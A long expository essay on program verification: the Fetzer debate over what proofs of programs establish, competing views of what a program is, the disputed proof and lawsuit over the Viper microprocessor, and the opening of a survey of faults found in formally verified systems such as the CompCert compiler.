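Bevier and his colleagues had a better case against the third step. That step follows from the first two only if verification could have no benefit other than a guarantee. If a proof makes predictions about a program more accurate, it can be very useful even without a guarantee.

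### Proof as evidence

Denning invited John Dobson and Brian Randell to put the quarrel in perspective. *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality*, which the magazine published in April 1989, criticized both sides. Barwise reports that Dobson and Randell accused Fetzer of confusing the reasons why something is so with the usually weaker reasons people have for believing it. A falling barometer is a reason to expect a storm, but it does not cause the storm. Dobson and Randell said that a proof likewise gives "merely evidential reasons" for thinking a program is correct, and that Fetzer had treated it as explaining why the program is correct.

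They held that a proof shows only that certain kinds of errors are impossible. Suppose a programmer writing Hoare's division program types `y < r` in place of `y ≤ r` as the condition for repeating the loop. The program still divides 17 by 5 correctly, so a test with those numbers would miss the mistake. But when it divides 10 by 5, it stops with quotient 1 and remainder 5. Anyone who attempts the proof will find the mistake without trying 10 and 5, because the new loop can stop when r equals y, whereas the specification requires r to be smaller than y. But a proof of the program cannot rule out a hardware fault, such as a loose wire in the processor.

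The accusation against Fetzer is not quite accurate. He had written that only "inconclusive relative verifications" are possible for physical things, which already treats a proof as evidence. Dobson and Randell also accepted his main premise, writing that the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly "can never be proven, only falsified". But their account is more useful than his. A hospital learns very little from hearing that the evidence for its software is "inconclusive", whereas it can use a list of the errors that the proof rules out to decide where to direct its tests.

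Timothy Colburn, who later joined Fetzer in editing a collection on the dispute, developed this idea in *Program verification, defeasible reasoning, and two views of computer science*. He argued that any method of showing that a physically running program is correct, whether by test or by proof, involves defeasible reasoning, meaning that further information could overturn the conclusion. He also pointed out that tests and proofs sometimes have different goals, so people need not always choose between them.

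Dobson and Randell complained that the researchers had oversold their work. They described a teacher who suggested that programs need no testing if people develop them by "correctness by construction", which builds the proof along with the program. Ladkin reread the piece in 2019 and called the story "an apt warning about overreach". He wrote that he had been lucky to work at the time with people who all knew that a proof was only part of the case for trusting a system. He thought that specialists in dependable software had since taken much of the message to heart, but he still knew of no good written guide to estimating how confident one should be, and the best guidance he could offer was to "ask Peter Bishop".

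People in the field still disagree about whether anyone believes the exaggerated version. In *Scalability of Formal Methods*, a 2014 exchange on the mailing list that later carried Ladkin's message, one member said he had met several people who seemed to expect a software proof to show what real chips would do in all circumstances. Another said he had never met one, and asked for names so that somebody could stop them "clouding the issues with such nonsense". Both accounts may be true, since specialists who talk mostly to other specialists would rarely meet anyone so confused.

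### Barwise on applied mathematics

In his review that September, Barwise ignored the complaints about Fetzer's competence. He thought people who practise any subject tend to feel that philosophers miss its main point, and to say that nobody can understand the subject without doing it. Mathematicians should recognise the temptation, he wrote, but such remarks cast doubt on the critic rather than on his argument.

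Barwise saw the quarrel as a case of an old puzzle about how applied mathematics is possible. Mathematicians reason about abstract things without making observations, yet their results help people deal with physical things. He described two ways this happens. People can state assumptions that seem true of the world and deduce their consequences, as with Euclid's geometry and Hoare's axioms for computer arithmetic. Or they can build a model from numbers, functions or sets, such as a network of Boolean functions, and prove theorems about the model. He thought most of computer science works in the second way.

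Both methods lead to conditional statements about the world. If the axioms are true, or if the model fits, the computer will behave as the theorem predicts. Mathematicians usually can't prove the "if" part, but Barwise thought their theorems were still useful because people often have good grounds for believing that part, usually because a model's predictions keep coming true. He concluded that applied mathematics may not guarantee knowledge of physical facts but can lead to "the next best thing", which he called justified true belief.

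Fetzer might have answered that a running program is a special case because it causes things to happen. Barwise replied that mathematicians can model causes too. An astronomer who calculates an orbit also deals with causes.

He called the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification". People working on a proof naturally treat the two as the same, because their intuitions about the real thing help them find theorems about the model, but they have to remember the difference once they finish. Someone commits the fallacy by saying, "We have proved that this program divides correctly, so this computer will print the right answer." This draws a conclusion about a physical computer from a proof about a program running on an ideal machine.

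Barwise thought that Fetzer understood this difference in the case of computers, but that his opponents often did not. He found the verification literature far from clear about whether its theorems concerned a model or the real thing. Edgar Daylight, a historian of computing, later made the same complaint about a large American research project on "the science of deep specification". He wrote that its researchers often say "computer program" when they mean a representation of one. This loose wording is harmless among people who know what it leaves out, but it can lead others to expect too much of verification.

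### Formal proofs as models of proofs

Barwise accused Fetzer of the same fallacy in his definition of proof, because Barwise regarded the logician's formal proof as only a model of the proofs that mathematicians give. One of his reasons was that there are as many systems of formal proof as logic textbooks, so they cannot all be the real notion of proof. He also cited the logician Georg Kreisel's observation that 99% of mathematicians do not know the rules of even one of these systems but still give correct proofs.

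The model can also be wrong. Logicians needed many attempts to state the usual rules correctly, especially those for "all" and "some", and Barwise noted that many published versions contain mistakes that let invalid reasoning count as proof. He also worried about the opposite error, that a proof checker built around a formal system might reject the most enlightening proof of a program, and he gave arguments from symmetry as his example. Lean now has a command for such arguments, but users still have to show that the other cases reduce to the one they treated.

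Barwise expected more serious harm from specifications. He thought people who equate proof with formal proof would assume that a specification must also be in a formal language, and might introduce an error when translating it from English. He recommended using the ordinary language of mathematicians instead, unless a computer was to generate or check the proof. Nearly all serious verification now uses a computer in this way, so his advice is hard to follow, but the translation can still introduce errors.

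Barwise was more hopeful than De Millo, Lipton and Perlis about long, dull proofs, because programming languages increasingly helped people divide programs into separate parts and programmers could write with verification in mind. In his admittedly limited experience, such proofs rarely needed much mathematical ingenuity, and he thought there was "something suspicious" about a program whose proof did. That would include the sorting program that W. D. Maurer solved on the interstate.

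### Program correctness and system correctness

Fetzer's argument concerned whether a machine carries out an algorithm. Barwise thought there was a bigger problem, which was that the algorithm itself might be wrong for the job. "Who really gives a damn", he asked, whether a program correctly computes an algorithm that nobody needed? He distinguished a correct program, which makes the machine carry out the intended algorithm, from a correct computer system, which does its intended job in the world. Proving a system correct would require a proof that the algorithm is right for the job, based on a reliable model of the computer, its users and its surroundings.

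Barwise wrote that people seldom study whether the algorithm is the right one, partly because they have fewer tools for it and partly because designers forget that their picture of the world is only a picture. Many so-called bugs in finished programs come from situations or uses that nobody expected. A good model of a user might have to include what she believes about the program, what she is likely to want, and whether she can use a mouse quickly and accurately. Barwise thought modelling a computer or the solar system was "a piece of cake" by comparison.

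Like Brian Cantwell Smith, whose *The Limits of Correctness* he cited here, he thought the danger was greatest in systems such as missile defence, where people might not live to correct the model after the first mistake. His distinction also separates Smith's objection from Fetzer's more clearly than either of them had. Better hardware would narrow the gap Fetzer described, but it would not help designers who had forgotten to account for the moon.

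Leveson, one of the ten who signed the protest, came to put this problem first. About thirty years later, in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, she discussed unsafe requirements and added that complete discrete mathematical models of complex physical systems "do not exist" (quoted in Daylight). This is consistent with the 1989 letter, which objected to Fetzer's picture of the field, not to the idea that proofs have limits.

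### Whether the defenders retreated from Hoare

None of the replies from 1989 shows that Fetzer's central claim was false. Ladkin tried to refute it with his specification that nothing can violate, and could not understand why "none of the smart people" who wrote to the magazine had thought of it. When he submitted a longer version to a journal, Dobson reviewed it and didn't like it. The letter writers and Dobson and Randell attacked Fetzer's account of the field and his pessimism. Their arguments about the pessimism were much stronger than his.

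Barwise noticed that none of the researchers questioned Fetzer's assumption that verification is about programs on physical computers. To keep that assumption, they described verification as a science and stopped describing it as mathematics. He saw this as backing away from Hoare's position that people can deduce a program's behaviour from its text, and thought they had given up "something important too quickly". He thought they could have kept the mathematics by saying that their theorems were about models.

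This is a good repair, though it comes close to Fetzer's distinction between absolute and relative verification. Barwise differed from Fetzer mainly in thinking that the evidence for a model of a computer is usually strong, so proofs are an effective way to make programs more reliable.

"Retreat" is also the wrong word for people such as Good, who had never held the position. Hoare had left the reliability of the electronics outside the proof, so his defenders had few claims of certainty about machines to give up.

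The researchers did make a concession about testing, which Hoare and McCarthy had hoped proofs would largely replace. In early 1990 Ardis and Gries publicly debated Fetzer on whether formal verification should be the principal method of assessing software's reliability in every phase of its development. According to Fetzer, they explicitly disavowed that thesis. Charlie Martin, Fetzer's opponent on the internet, complained that the thesis was badly phrased, but agreed that nobody could support it as it stood. He would have been closer to accepting a thesis about "formal methods" in general, because he took these to include the mathematics of failure rates and queues.

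## Whether a program is a text, an abstract object or a physical process

Fetzer and his critics often used the word "program" for different things, so they also disagreed on what a program proof is about. The US government had trouble with the word too. In the 1990s the State Department blocked the export of a cryptography book with its floppy disk, because officials regarded strong encryption software as a dangerous machine. The book could be exported without the disk, although the same programs were printed in it. *Software, Abstraction, and Ontology* (Colburn 1999) used the case to ask what kind of thing a program is.

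The three main views are that a program is a text with a formal meaning, an abstract object that many copies share, or a physical process in a machine. A short Java procedure from Reiner Hähnle, a computer scientist in Darmstadt who works on verification, helps to compare them (Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*).

```
int m(int i) {
    System.out.println(i);
    return i + 1;
}
```

The procedure m takes a whole number, prints it and returns the next one. Java stores such numbers in 32 bits, so the largest is 2,147,483,647. Given that number, m returns −2,147,483,648, because Java's arithmetic wraps round.

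### A text with a formal meaning

If a program is a text, m is the four lines above. If the programmer leaves out a semicolon, the text is wrong and the Java compiler will reject it. But the characters alone don't determine whether a text that compiles does the right thing. Raymond Turner argues in *Programming languages as technical artifacts* that the "naked strings" of a language cannot determine when a program is correct until someone gives them a meaning.

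The line `return i + 1;` is legal in Java, C and Python. In Python, where whole numbers can grow until memory is full, it always gives the next number. For the largest 32-bit number, it gives the wrong answer in Java, and the C standard does not define the answer. A proof about a program's text therefore also depends on a language definition, which is why Hoare needed axioms for overflow. On this view, m is wrong if its text, read by the rules of Java, describes a result that the specification forbids, and anyone can discover this without a computer.

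In 1980, the US Congress treated programs as texts by putting them under copyright. Wiggershaus (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, a doctoral thesis on what programs are, recalls that the writer John Hersey dissented from the commission behind the change. Hersey objected that copyright had never before covered communication with machines.

But a proof doesn't depend on every detail of the text. If a programmer renames i as n throughout, the text changes but a proof about the program's results still holds. This suggests that the proof is about something the two texts have in common.

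### An abstract object and its copies

Hähnle describes the meaning of m as a set of pairs, each consisting of an input and the output it produces:

{ …, (−1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2), …, (2147483647, −2147483648) }

In *Meanings as programs*, Bertrand Meyer and Reto Weber go further and identify a program with a mathematical object of this kind. They contrast programming with physics, where a physicist builds a mathematical model of a wave, deduces something from the model and applies the result to the wave. They hold that programming doesn't need this last step, because the mathematical object is the program and a programming language is only a notation for it. They treat specifications as objects of the same kind and define correctness using the ordinary subset relation.

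Suppose the specification of m is the set of all pairs (n, n + 1), where n is a whole number. The set for m has 4,294,967,296 pairs, and all but one belong to the specification. That one pair makes m wrong, and the error is as certain as any fact of arithmetic.

An abstract object can have many instances. Philosophers call the letter e a type and each occurrence of it on this page a token. If a million phones contain m, all of them have the same overflow. One car can have a defect that others of its model lack, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that copies of a program cannot differ in this way while the hardware works. One proof covers every copy of m, whereas a manufacturer has to inspect every brake. But a spare copy gives no protection against a design error.

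Critics of this answer point out that numbers and sets were not created at any particular time, while somebody wrote m on a particular day. The philosopher Nurbay Irmak replies that software is an abstract artefact, which has no location but begins to exist when someone creates it and stops existing when every copy is gone and nobody remembers it. Philosophers of art have long had the same problem with symphonies. Whether a program is invented or discovered matters for copyright, but it doesn't affect the validity of a proof about m.

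### A process in a machine

The third answer is that m is something that happens in a computer. Colburn wrote that the programs that drive machines consist of electron charges, magnetic fields and pulses of light, which people interpret as binary numbers. On this view, m has a location and can cause events. Some of the earliest programs were plainly physical, since people programmed the ENIAC computer of the 1940s by setting its switches.

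In 1978 the philosopher James Moor questioned whether software and hardware are two kinds of thing. He argued that people can examine any program either as symbols or as a physical state, and that no program exists without some physical form, even if it is only ink on paper. He thought the distinction depends on what a person can change. In a passage that Wiggershaus quotes, Moor imagines a factory worker who replaces circuits and thinks of this as giving the computer instructions. Much of the machine may be software to that worker, while a programmer who writes in machine language will call the same circuits hardware.

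Moor's argument makes it hard to settle the dispute by assigning proofs to software and tests to hardware. Engineers also write circuit designs as text and prove theorems about them. But Fetzer needed only the difference between a circuit and its description, which Moor's argument leaves in place.

If m is a physical process, the claim that it returns i + 1 is a claim about a device. *Computational Intention*, also by Turner, holds that only experiment can establish such a claim. The process goes wrong if, say, a stray particle flips a bit and the machine returns 7 for the input 4. But the electrons still obey the laws of physics, so we cannot tell from physics alone that 7 is the wrong answer.

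### Colburn's two clocks

Colburn tried to accommodate both views by calling software a "concrete abstraction". He rejected an earlier description of software as a machine that happens to be made of text. He argued that nobody can build a physical machine out of text, and that the idea comes from confusing the medium that describes software with the medium that executes it.

He followed the statement c = a + b through the usual translations. A compiler turns it into three assembly-language instructions, and an assembler turns those into three 32-digit strings of zeros and ones. All of these are still descriptions. The text becomes a mechanism when something puts the machine's memory cells into states that people have agreed to read as 0 and 1. Programmers once did this by hand, flipping a switch up or down for each digit.

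To explain how the abstract and the concrete are related, Colburn borrowed from theories of mind and body. He ruled out any causal link because numbers and electrons cannot act on each other. He also doubted that talk of zeros and ones could be reduced to talk of physical states, since the same digits can be represented by charges in a chip, holes in a paper tape or positions of gears. That left pre-established harmony, an old theory that God set mind and body to keep the same time, like two clocks. Few philosophers accept this about minds. For programs, Colburn replaced God with the programmers and engineers who make the machine's states match the abstract computation.

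Irmak objected that nothing can be both abstract and concrete if abstract things lack a location and concrete things have one. The clock comparison avoids this objection by treating the abstract and the concrete as two separate things, but then Colburn's phrase no longer fits, because it describes a single thing. Fetzer's worry also remains, since engineers can fail to keep the clocks together. And if the clocks disagree, nobody can tell which is wrong by looking at them.

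### The specification as a standard

Turner's answer is that people decide in advance which of the two has authority. Imagine finding m on a scrap of paper without knowing any Java. You run it on a few numbers and guess that it always returns the next one. When it turns 2,147,483,647 into a negative number, you give up the guess and leave m alone, because the guess was a theory about m. Now imagine that you had asked a programmer for a procedure that returns the next number. After the same result, you keep the sentence and have the programmer change m. (Turner's own example finds greatest common divisors.)

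The sentence means the same thing both times, but in the second case it is a specification. It has what Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, calls "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". Machines can also be treated either way. If a physicist's description of a billiard ball proves false, the physicist must change the description, but if a chip adds 4 and 1 to get 7, the engineer rejects the chip. The philosopher William Duncan holds that a program is itself a specification for the machine that runs it.

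This gives defenders of verification a reply to Fetzer, who treated the axioms about a machine as predictions that experience might refute. If the axioms are also a standard, a machine that violates them has miscomputed, and nobody needs to withdraw the axioms. Without some standard, nothing would count as a miscomputation. For example, a machine that returns 7 for the input 4, and i + 1 for every other input i, perfectly computes the function that has exactly those values.

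Even when a circuit works properly, what it computes depends on how its voltages are interpreted. A gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high voltage stands for 1. If high voltage stands for 0, the same gate computes OR, because its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0.

In 1950 Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where the machine departs from its instructions, from errors of conclusion, where it follows them but still fails at its task. Fresco and Primiero developed this into a fuller classification in 2013, in which faulty hardware is only one source of error. They would class a bit flip in m as an operational malfunction and a missing semicolon as a slip. The specification can also be wrong. Suppose it requires m to take any 32-bit number and return a 32-bit number that is larger by one. No program can do this, because the largest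 32-bit number has no 32-bit successor, so the error is in the specification and is not the programmer's fault.

The reply corrects Fetzer's account of what the axioms are for, but it doesn't refute his conclusion. A standard lets us judge that a machine has malfunctioned but doesn't prevent the malfunction, just as a speed limit doesn't stop drivers from speeding. Turner also calls his account an idealisation, because people revise specifications that turn out to be too expensive, physically impossible or different from what the client wanted.

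A specification usually begins as a theory of what the client needs. Developers test the theory in interviews and then, in a phrase Turner takes from Wittgenstein, harden it "into a rule". Smith's problem arises here, because a theory of the sky that omits the moon can become the standard by which engineers judge a radar. Alessandro Buda and Giuseppe Primiero argued in 2024 that users, sellers and lawmakers also help to determine what counts as correct. If i is a patient's identification number, m might meet its specification and still break a privacy law by printing i.

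### Program and code

Hähnle proposes using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what a machine executes. He accuses Fetzer of confusing the two, because Fetzer showed that nobody can formally verify code and then concluded that nobody can verify programs. This is unfair, since Fetzer had distinguished four senses of "program" and allowed conclusive proofs for two of them. The two men mostly use the word for different things.

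Hähnle also argues, much as Bevier and his colleagues did in 1989, that the gap between program and code is hardly noticeable in practice. He points out that the tools that turn programs into code introduce very few mistakes, and that memory and communication systems correct many of their own errors.

But Hähnle thinks his own distinction is insufficient, because the text of m does not determine which mathematical object it stands for. Somebody has to decide whether printing matters, and a full specification of the print statement would have to describe any attached device. Somebody also has to choose the arithmetic. Under Java's rules, multiplying 2 by 1,073,741,824 gives −2,147,483,648, and a specification of multiplication that covers all such cases is surprisingly hard to write. Most verification tools therefore let people reason with the unlimited whole numbers of mathematics. Hähnle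 admits that this is generally incorrect but justifies it by the intended use, since people normally call such procedures only with numbers small enough to avoid the problem.

With that option switched on, someone can prove that m always returns i + 1, but a phone with flawless hardware will still return a negative number for the largest input. The proof is valid, but it is about a different abstract object from the one Java defines. Hähnle says the choice of model depends on the purpose, which may be economic or political.

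Edgar Daylight uses a similar distinction to criticize the deep specification project. He separates the mathematical program from three things that represent it: the text on paper, the text on a screen and the computer program, which exists electronically in one particular machine. Andrew Appel, who leads the project, and his colleagues wrote that what people prove about a program "will actually hold when the program runs". Daylight argues that this is a category mistake (Barwise's Fallacy of Identification), because "program" refers first to the mathematical program and then to the electronic one.

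The sentence is a mistake as a report of a theorem, but reasonable as a prediction about machines that work as designed. Daylight himself says that verification has a lot to offer in practice, and mainly asks researchers to use correct terms when they address engineers in industry.

### How much of the dispute is verbal

Wiggershaus uses a simple example to show that "program" has several related senses. People say, "That program is well written. It runs fast." The first sentence is about a text and the second about a process, yet nobody notices the change. He concludes that there are texts, abstract objects and machines, which people connect by using a machine to carry out a computation, so we need not posit a single object with a dual nature. He therefore treats implementation as a three-part relation that includes the person using the machine. This fits Turner's view, since a circuit does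 not itself determine what counts as its correct behavior.

Part of the dispute is therefore about words. Fetzer, Hähnle and Daylight all accept that people can prove theorems about abstract programs, and that no theorem settles what a particular laptop will do. Meyer and Weber can call the set of pairs the program, and Daylight can call it a model of the program, without disagreeing about any input or output of m. The choice of word can still have consequences, as it did for the author with the floppy disk.

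Other disagreements remain however the terms are defined. Hähnle considers the gap between the mathematics and the machine negligible for most purposes, while Fetzer thought it too wide for anyone to rely on proof alone in radiation therapy. Evidence of how real systems have performed might settle that question. Whatever the definitions, the people who use m also have to decide whether they need Java's arithmetic or the mathematician's before anyone can prove m right or wrong.

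## The Viper microprocessor and the claim that it was proven correct

In January 1991 a small English company, Charter Technologies, took legal action against the Ministry of Defence over a microprocessor called Viper. Researchers at a defence laboratory had designed Viper for uses where a failure could kill people, and its sellers advertised a mathematical proof that it was correct. Charter alleged, among other things, that this claim was a misrepresentation. Avra Cohn, the Cambridge researcher who had done most of the proof work, had warned in 1988 against calling the chip "verified" without explaining what that meant.

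### A chip simple enough to reason about

John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed Viper at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern. Cullyer complained in *Hardware integrity* that makers of commercial microprocessors documented the instructions imprecisely and changed the designs while the chips were on sale. Kershaw (1987) added in *The VIPER Microprocessor* that exhaustively testing even the simplest microprocessor would take billions of years.

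The team kept Viper simple so that people could reason about it. It needs fewer gates than the Z80, a popular chip of the time, and has no interrupts, the signals that make an ordinary processor break off one task to deal with another. It also has no division instruction, so a programmer has to supply a routine, such as Hoare's repeated subtraction, which would be slow. When an ordinary addition gives a result too large for 32 bits, Viper stops and signals an error, whereas Java would wrap round to a negative number. Kershaw thought the worst response to an error was to carry on and corrupt the rest of the system.

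### Four descriptions of one processor

Even for such a small chip, nobody in the 1980s could prove directly that the network of gates followed the instruction set. MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that the team therefore planned a chain of proofs connecting four descriptions of the chip.

| Level | What it describes | Link to a higher level by 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | How each instruction changes the memory and registers | None needed |
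| Major state | The events within an instruction, such as fetching it or reading memory | Complete machine-checked proof |
| Block | Components such as the arithmetic unit, and the connections between them | Unfinished proof, aimed directly at the top level |
| Gate | The circuit in enough detail to manufacture it | Simulation |

Cullyer took three weeks to link the top and major-state levels with pencil and paper. Cohn then did the same with HOL, a program that builds proofs out of small logical steps. She needed six months and more than a million steps, and she found mistakes in both descriptions. In the major-state description, for example, the processor checked whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one it had just fetched. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, pointed out that this invalidated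 Cullyer's proof.

Cohn's proof used corrected descriptions, but it established less than its length suggests. Both levels of description use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so she could prove that they agreed without working out what the unit does. They would still have agreed if that expression had given wrong sums.

The block level does describe the arithmetic. Cohn wrote a formal version of it and derived what it does for every type of instruction, which took about seven million steps. She still had to prove that these results matched the top level, but time and interest were running out, and HOL had no library of facts about strings of bits. In *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (1988), she therefore described the proof as only "partially completed".

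For example, nobody had proved in HOL that the top-level and block descriptions of addition give the same 32-bit result. In the top-level description, the processor lengthens each 32-bit number by copying its leading bit, adds the two and keeps the last 32 bits of the sum. In the block description, it adds the numbers without lengthening them and keeps the last 32 bits. With four bits in place of 32, adding 1101 and 0110 directly gives 10011. Copying the leading bits first gives 11101 + 00110 = 100011. Both sums end in 0011. The last four bits will always agree, because copying a leading 1 adds 16 to the number, which cannot change the last four bits of the sum. A person can see this quickly, but in other cases the agreement was much less obvious.

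Pygott compared the gates with the blocks using a kind of simulation he called intelligent exhaustion, which reduces the number of tests by treating some inputs as unknown. For example, an AND gate with 32 inputs has more than four billion input patterns, but its output is 0 if any input is 0. One test can therefore set the first input to 0 and leave the rest unknown, the next can set the first to 1 and the second to 0 and leave the rest unknown, and so on. These 32 tests, plus one in which every input is 1, cover every pattern.

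This method found mistakes in the manufacturers' early designs, but the team never proved that its roughly 6,000 test patterns covered every case. It also worked badly for addition, where the number of tests roughly doubles with each extra bit. The team therefore tested the arithmetic unit in four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments to show that eight slices would work together. The simulator used a different language from Cohn's proofs, and nobody had proved the translation between the two correct. In a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, Kershaw later wrote that the team had repeated the low-level checks on a newer Viper in August 1989 with a better method. The new checks confirmed the whole design apart from some circuits for comparing two processors.

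A complete chain would still have omitted some of Viper's safety features. The processor stops if the memory fails to reply within 63 clock cycles, and an operator can reset it from outside. Neither feature appears in the top-level description, so a proof of agreement with that description could not show that either worked. Brock and Hunt also noticed that the top level defines addition as an operation on strings of bits, with no theorem relating the strings to whole numbers. Applying Hoare's division proof to a program on Viper would first have required such theorems.

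### Cohn's argument

Cohn argued in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that no proof can show that a chip does what its designers intended, because logic applies to neither a chip nor an intention. The intention is in the designers' minds, and the chip is an object that people can only observe and measure. A proof can show that formal descriptions of the two agree, but not that either description is accurate. Smith's objection concerned the description of what people want, and Fetzer's concerned the description of the machine. Cohn combined both objections in one argument and supported it with examples from her own work.

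She denied that these were "merely philosophical quibbles". The mistakes she found in the top and major-state descriptions were in neither the intended design nor the finished chips. If the two descriptions had happened to agree despite these mistakes, a proof would have been about a different processor from the one the designers intended and built.

The mistakes never reached the chips because, as far as Cohn could tell, the manufacturers worked from different documents. They had already begun making chips when she started on the major-state proof. The proofs were less useful as a result, since correcting a mistake that was never in a chip does not make the chip safer. Cohn asked how much extra security verification currently provided, though she meant this as a reason to continue the research.

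The block level caused further trouble because its designers had used formulas to describe what happened inside each block but a drawing to show how the blocks were connected. HOL could not reason about a drawing, so Cohn had to turn it into formulas. She did this partly by guesswork, using matching names of lines and variables and notes in the text. Her first version swapped two line names. She derived plausible-looking results from it and noticed the mistake only later, through what she called "an unsystematic inspection".

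If she had finished the comparison with the top level, it might well have exposed the swapped names, since a processor with crossed wires will usually produce some wrong results. But the comparison could not have exposed a similar mistake in the reset circuit, which the top level omits.

Cohn therefore objected to the word "verified" on its own, and wanted anyone who used it to say which levels the proof connected, which features it left out and what it assumed. Her own results for the block level assumed that nobody reset the processor in the middle of an instruction and that the memory always responded in time. A theorem states such conditions, but an advertisement can easily leave them out. The block level also omitted the transistors and the timing of signals, where she thought unsuspected errors were particularly likely.

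Cohn quoted two pieces of Viper sales literature. One included a promise of "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it", which she allowed might be just an imprecise use of words. According to the other, the gate-level design "has been proven to conform" to the specification. She wrote that this "could be called a false claim", because she knew of no formal proof at or near the gate level. If people took such statements to mean that the design could not fail, the results could be catastrophic.

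Cohn also guessed, while disclaiming any expertise in reliability, that a design verified only at a fairly abstract level did not yet seem much safer than any other for controlling something very hazardous. Her argument supports the view that such proofs still contributed little to the safety of real systems, but it is less convincing as a judgement on Viper itself. Viper was simpler than other chips and stopped when it detected an error, and both features would have been useful without any proof.

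### The assessment for NASA

NASA commissioned a review of Viper from Computational Logic, a Texas company that was developing its own verified microprocessor. Its researchers Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt interviewed the designers and the Cambridge team in April 1989. They accepted only Cohn's proof linking the top and major-state levels as a complete formal proof. Cohn had bypassed the major-state level in her later work, so that proof was not part of the final argument. Brock and Hunt wrote that engineers had verified Viper in the traditional sense, by extensive simulation and informal checks, but concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified".

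Computational Logic had a commercial interest in finding fault with a rival, but its findings matched Cohn's. MacKenzie reports that Cullyer, who had since left the defence laboratory, repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin of a draft.

In his foreword, Kershaw conceded that, "as Fetzer and others have pointed out", nobody can strictly claim a proof of a physical device. This was generous but did not answer the main criticism. Brock and Hunt had found gaps between one description of the chip and another, where proofs were possible but nobody had completed them.

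Kershaw had made the same concession in November 1987, when he wrote that proof in the mathematical sense "is not meaningful for a physical object". But in the next paragraph he wrote that formal techniques had shown that the design implied the top-level specification. Six months later, Cohn reported that she had not finished proving this even for the blocks.

### The lawsuit

Charter obtained a licence to sell Viper technology in 1988. By July 1990 its customer Teknis, an Australian company, was threatening to sue, according to a Computer Weekly article that Windley forwarded in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (1990). Teknis had spent 18 months using Viper in a control system for railway signals and crossings, in a project worth 12 million Australian dollars. It wanted assurances from Charter and the Ministry that the chip lived up to their claims. Charter said it had not seen Cohn's 1988 report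 until mid-1989. The Ministry replied that the matter was one "of interpretation of the words used to describe the dependability of Viper".

Viper was selling badly for other reasons too. MacKenzie writes that customers preferred familiar microprocessors, even with known bugs, and that Viper was too slow and simple for many purposes. Government policy also prevented the Ministry from requiring its contractors to use the chip. Charter first sought compensation informally, then complained to members of parliament and the press, and finally went to the High Court.

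While the case was pending, the MP Tam Dalyell asked the Ministry about its "premature announcements" of Viper's reliability. Kenneth Carlisle, a defence minister, told Parliament on 23 May 1991 that there was "debate among theoreticians" about how far Viper was proved in a formal mathematical sense. He added that nobody had found an error in the design and that the Ministry considered it the best available for safety-critical use. He also said that the Ministry was not using Viper in any safety-critical system of its own (Hansard, 1991).

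The Ministry had taken a side in that debate seven weeks earlier, on 5 April, when it issued a standard for safety-critical software. The standard distinguished a formal proof, defined much as Fetzer had defined it, from a "rigorous argument" of the kind scientists publish in journals. MacKenzie quotes its warning that a rigorous argument "is not a Formal Proof and is no substitute for it". By that definition, most of the chain for Viper was not a formal proof.

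No court ruled on the question, because Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard. The Ministry's written defence is confidential, so it is unclear whether its lawyers would have argued for a looser definition of proof. Martyn Thomas, the head of a software company, argued for one after the lawsuit ended. In a message that MacKenzie quotes, he objected that if only formal proofs count, "most of mathematics is unproven and unprovable". He thought the social processes by which mathematicians accept proofs were good enough for engineers. Thomas was defending a claim of verification by appealing to the same processes that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had used in 1979 to argue against program verification.

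MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw in the controversy a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. The disagreement is real, but Viper's proof had gaps even by Thomas's standard. A proof by cases has to show that the list of cases is complete, and nobody had shown this for the 6,000 test patterns. Cullyer's hand proof was informal in the way Thomas approved of, but its conclusion was false. A judge might therefore have been able to decide whether the gate-level design "has been proven" without deciding whether proofs must be formal.

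### Fetzer's straw man in the sales literature

In 1989 Fetzer's critics had accused him of attacking a claim that nobody made. That was fair as a description of the research literature, but Viper's sellers did make the claim when they advertised a proof about "the chip". Fetzer's argument would still have been of little use to Teknis, because it applies to every processor, including one with a complete chain of proofs. Teknis could not have learned from it that the proof for Viper's arithmetic unit was unfinished. Cohn, who had signed one of the letters against Fetzer, gave buyers that information.

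Cohn's work also counts against the view that unreadable proofs are worthless. Nobody was going to read a million steps of logic, but producing them exposed errors that Cullyer's short proof had missed. People could then examine what she had proved and assumed, as Brock and Hunt did, without following every step.

Brock and Hunt saw no sign that anyone would ever finish the block-level proof. MacKenzie's notes list further work done by 1993, including a formal verification of the arithmetic unit by Wai Wong at Cambridge and a new verification of Viper by Jeffrey Joyce and two colleagues. Joyce and his colleagues described a virtuoso performance becoming "routine practice".

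## Where formally verified systems have gone wrong

Since Viper, researchers have completed machine-checked proofs for much larger systems, including a C compiler and the core of an operating system. Other people have then searched these systems for faults, so there is now evidence about where proofs fail to protect their users. In September 1989, during the quarrel over Fetzer's article, McCarthy listed five ways in which a verified program could still go wrong:

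1. The machine may fail.
2. The manual may describe the machine incorrectly.
3. The compiler may be incorrect.
4. The program that checks the proof may be faulty.
5. The specification may not describe what the customer wanted.

He added that people would be much better off if the first of these were the usual reason for failures.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

CompCert, a C compiler developed under Xavier Leroy, has a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the original C program requires. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of tests on eleven compilers, including CompCert. The researchers used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, each of which printed a number computed from the final values of its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions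 and compared the numbers. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

The C standard leaves 191 kinds of operation undefined and lets the compiler choose the behavior of 52 more. Csmith had to generate programs whose results did not depend on any of these, because otherwise two compilers could disagree and both be correct. Treating the majority result as correct could also fail if most compilers made the same mistake, but the team never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

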